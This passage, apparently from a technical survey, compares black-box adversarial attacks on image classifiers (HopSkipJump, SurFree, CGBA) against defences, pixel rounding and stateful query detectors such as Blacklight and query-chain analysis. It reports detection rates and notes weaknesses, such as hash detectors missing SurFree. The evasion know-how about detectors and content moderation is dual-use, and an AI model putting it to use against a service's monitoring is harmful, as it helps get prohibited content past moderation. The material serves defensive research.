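With JPEG compression, the attack begins about as well as on the undefended network, but the next 700 queries reduce the distortion by only 6 percent, compared with 67 percent without the defence. This suggests that compression mostly obstructs the search, probably by removing many of the tiny differences between probes. After adversarial training, the distortion is already twice as large at 300 queries, which suggests that the boundary is farther away. Paiton and colleagues' measurements of that distance support this.

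Comparing defences at a single query budget can be misleading. Of the five defences, Feature Scatter has the largest distortion at 300 queries and the smallest at 10,000, where its distortion is still falling.

HopSkipJump's results differ from those in the table by at most 0.003, so the tangent jump has no real advantage under this measure. In untargeted attacks measured by Euclidean distortion, the semi-ellipsoid version did better than HopSkipJump against JPEG compression and feature distillation, and about the same against adversarial training and TRADES.

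On adversarially trained ImageNet networks, HopSkipJump performed better than both versions of Tangent Attack in untargeted attacks but worse than both in targeted ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that very curved boundaries explain the untargeted result. Reza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same public collection, using 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones. CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the older attacks in the untargeted test and were also effective in the targeted one.

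The result doesn't establish Reza and colleagues' explanation, a flatter boundary, because CGBA also led on undefended networks.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. An attacker who runs the network locally can submit values between these levels, but one who queries a service that accepts only such files must round them. Rounding to the nearest level changes a value by about 0.29 levels (root mean square). Over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, that is a Euclidean distance of about 0.44 when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

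Rounding hardly matters in short attacks. SurFree's median distortion of 8.44 after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of 5.5 levels, and rounding would increase the distortion to only about 8.45. Rounding also had little effect on the Tencent test, where the strictest limit was 2.6 levels.

CGBA's median distance of 0.59 after 20,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of only 0.39 levels per value. If the original is an 8-bit image, rounding cancels every change smaller than half a level. For normally distributed changes, about 80 percent of the values would return to their original level, and most of the rest would change by a full level. The rounded image would be farther from the original, at about 0.68, but would go only about 90 percent as far in the intended direction, so it would probably no longer be adversarial.

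Rounding also interferes with the search. CGBA's probes change a typical colour value by at most about 0.0002, or a twentieth of a level. Rounding leaves about 96 percent of the values unaffected by the probe and makes the others jump by a whole level. Near the boundary, the label may switch back and forth along the arc because neighbouring images round differently. Repeating a query can't correct this, since the same file always gets the same label. All these effects have been calculated, not measured on a service.

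### Monitoring the sequence of queries

Attack queries resemble one another in ways that most ordinary queries don't. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that this happens because each step of an attack is small and because an attacker who sees only labels has to query many points near the current image. Plane searches produce such queries because their binary searches end with a series of almost identical images.

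A stateful defence is a detector that stores features of past queries and compares each new query's features with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such a defence as a classifier, a feature extractor, a query store and a similarity threshold. *Blacklight* (2020) notes that the first such detector needed a trained similarity encoder and existed only for small images. The Blacklight detector rounds pixel values coarsely, turns short stretches of them into hashes, and flags an image that shares many hashes with an earlier one.

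*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) includes SurFree in its tests. Its detector links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the resulting chains. Attack queries made up 1 percent of the traffic. The table gives the coverage of each detector, including PIHA, another detector based on hashes.

| Data set | Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | Chain of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 95% | 95% | 98% |
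| ImageNet | QEBA | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| ImageNet | SurFree | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 95% | 97% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | QEBA | 95% | 97% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | SurFree | 7% | 53% | 81% |

The paper attributes the hash detectors' poor coverage of SurFree to their high similarity thresholds. SurFree's test images on the circle differ much more than HopSkipJump's probes do, so a threshold set for near-copies misses most of them. Yet it reports that both hash detectors reduced the success of these standard attacks to zero, despite the low coverage of SurFree. On ImageNet, the chain detector needed 18 queries on average to detect SurFree, which needed 645 to succeed without a defence.

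A low threshold can also flag innocent users, such as someone who submits stills from a fixed camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) included such stills in their tests for *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Blacklight detected 98 percent of HopSkipJump's attack queries on ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 37 percent. Tuning it removed the false alarms but cut detection to 50 percent.

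Lee and colleagues' own detector had a detection rate of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. It first looks for similar images, then checks whether the class probabilities in a group are correlated over time. The defender can see these probabilities even when the attacker sees only labels. The second check relies on the fact that each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, unlike stills from a camera. The tests didn't include a search along a circle.

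Another approach compares the changes between successive queries. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) calculate the cosine of the angle between each change and the next. For random probes *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ around one boundary point, the changes are *r*₂ − *r*₁ and *r*₃ − *r*₂. In a high-dimensional space the probes are almost perpendicular to each other and equally long, so the cosine is close to −½. A binary search along a straight line gives a cosine of 1 or −1.

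Park and colleagues trained a small network to recognise these patterns. It detected at least 99.99 percent of HopSkipJump sequences on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They didn't test the plane searches, but CGBA's probes should give the same cosine of −½. SurFree's fixed test angles should also be recognisable, since every cosine between successive changes is −0.985 when all six tests from 30 to −10 degrees fail.

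### When some queries cost more

A raw query count leaves out the extra penalty for flagged images, as Debenedetti and colleagues object. In content moderation the original image is prohibited, so the costly queries are the non-adversarial ones. Salmani and colleagues write the total cost as

*c*\* *N*₋ + *N*₊,

where *N*₋ and *N*₊ are the numbers of non-adversarial and adversarial queries and *c*\* is the relative cost of a non-adversarial one. About half of the queries in existing attacks are non-adversarial. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about 20 posts.

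This measure may be less favourable to SurFree than a raw count. All six queries on a failed direction are non-adversarial. If half of the directions fail, and a successful one takes three or four tests and five halvings, about three quarters of all queries are non-adversarial. CGBA's share should be closer to half, because its probes fall on both sides of the boundary. With *c*\* = 10, 1,000 queries would count as about 7,800 for SurFree and 5,500 for CGBA. These figures are rough, but a difference of about 40 percent could change which attack is better at small budgets.

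A detector that monitors the sequence of queries can flag both adversarial and non-adversarial queries. If the service blocks the attacker at the first alarm, the attack should be judged by how much it achieves before then. Lee and colleagues' detector needed about 45 queries to raise an alarm on ImageNet, while most comparisons of these attacks begin at several hundred queries.
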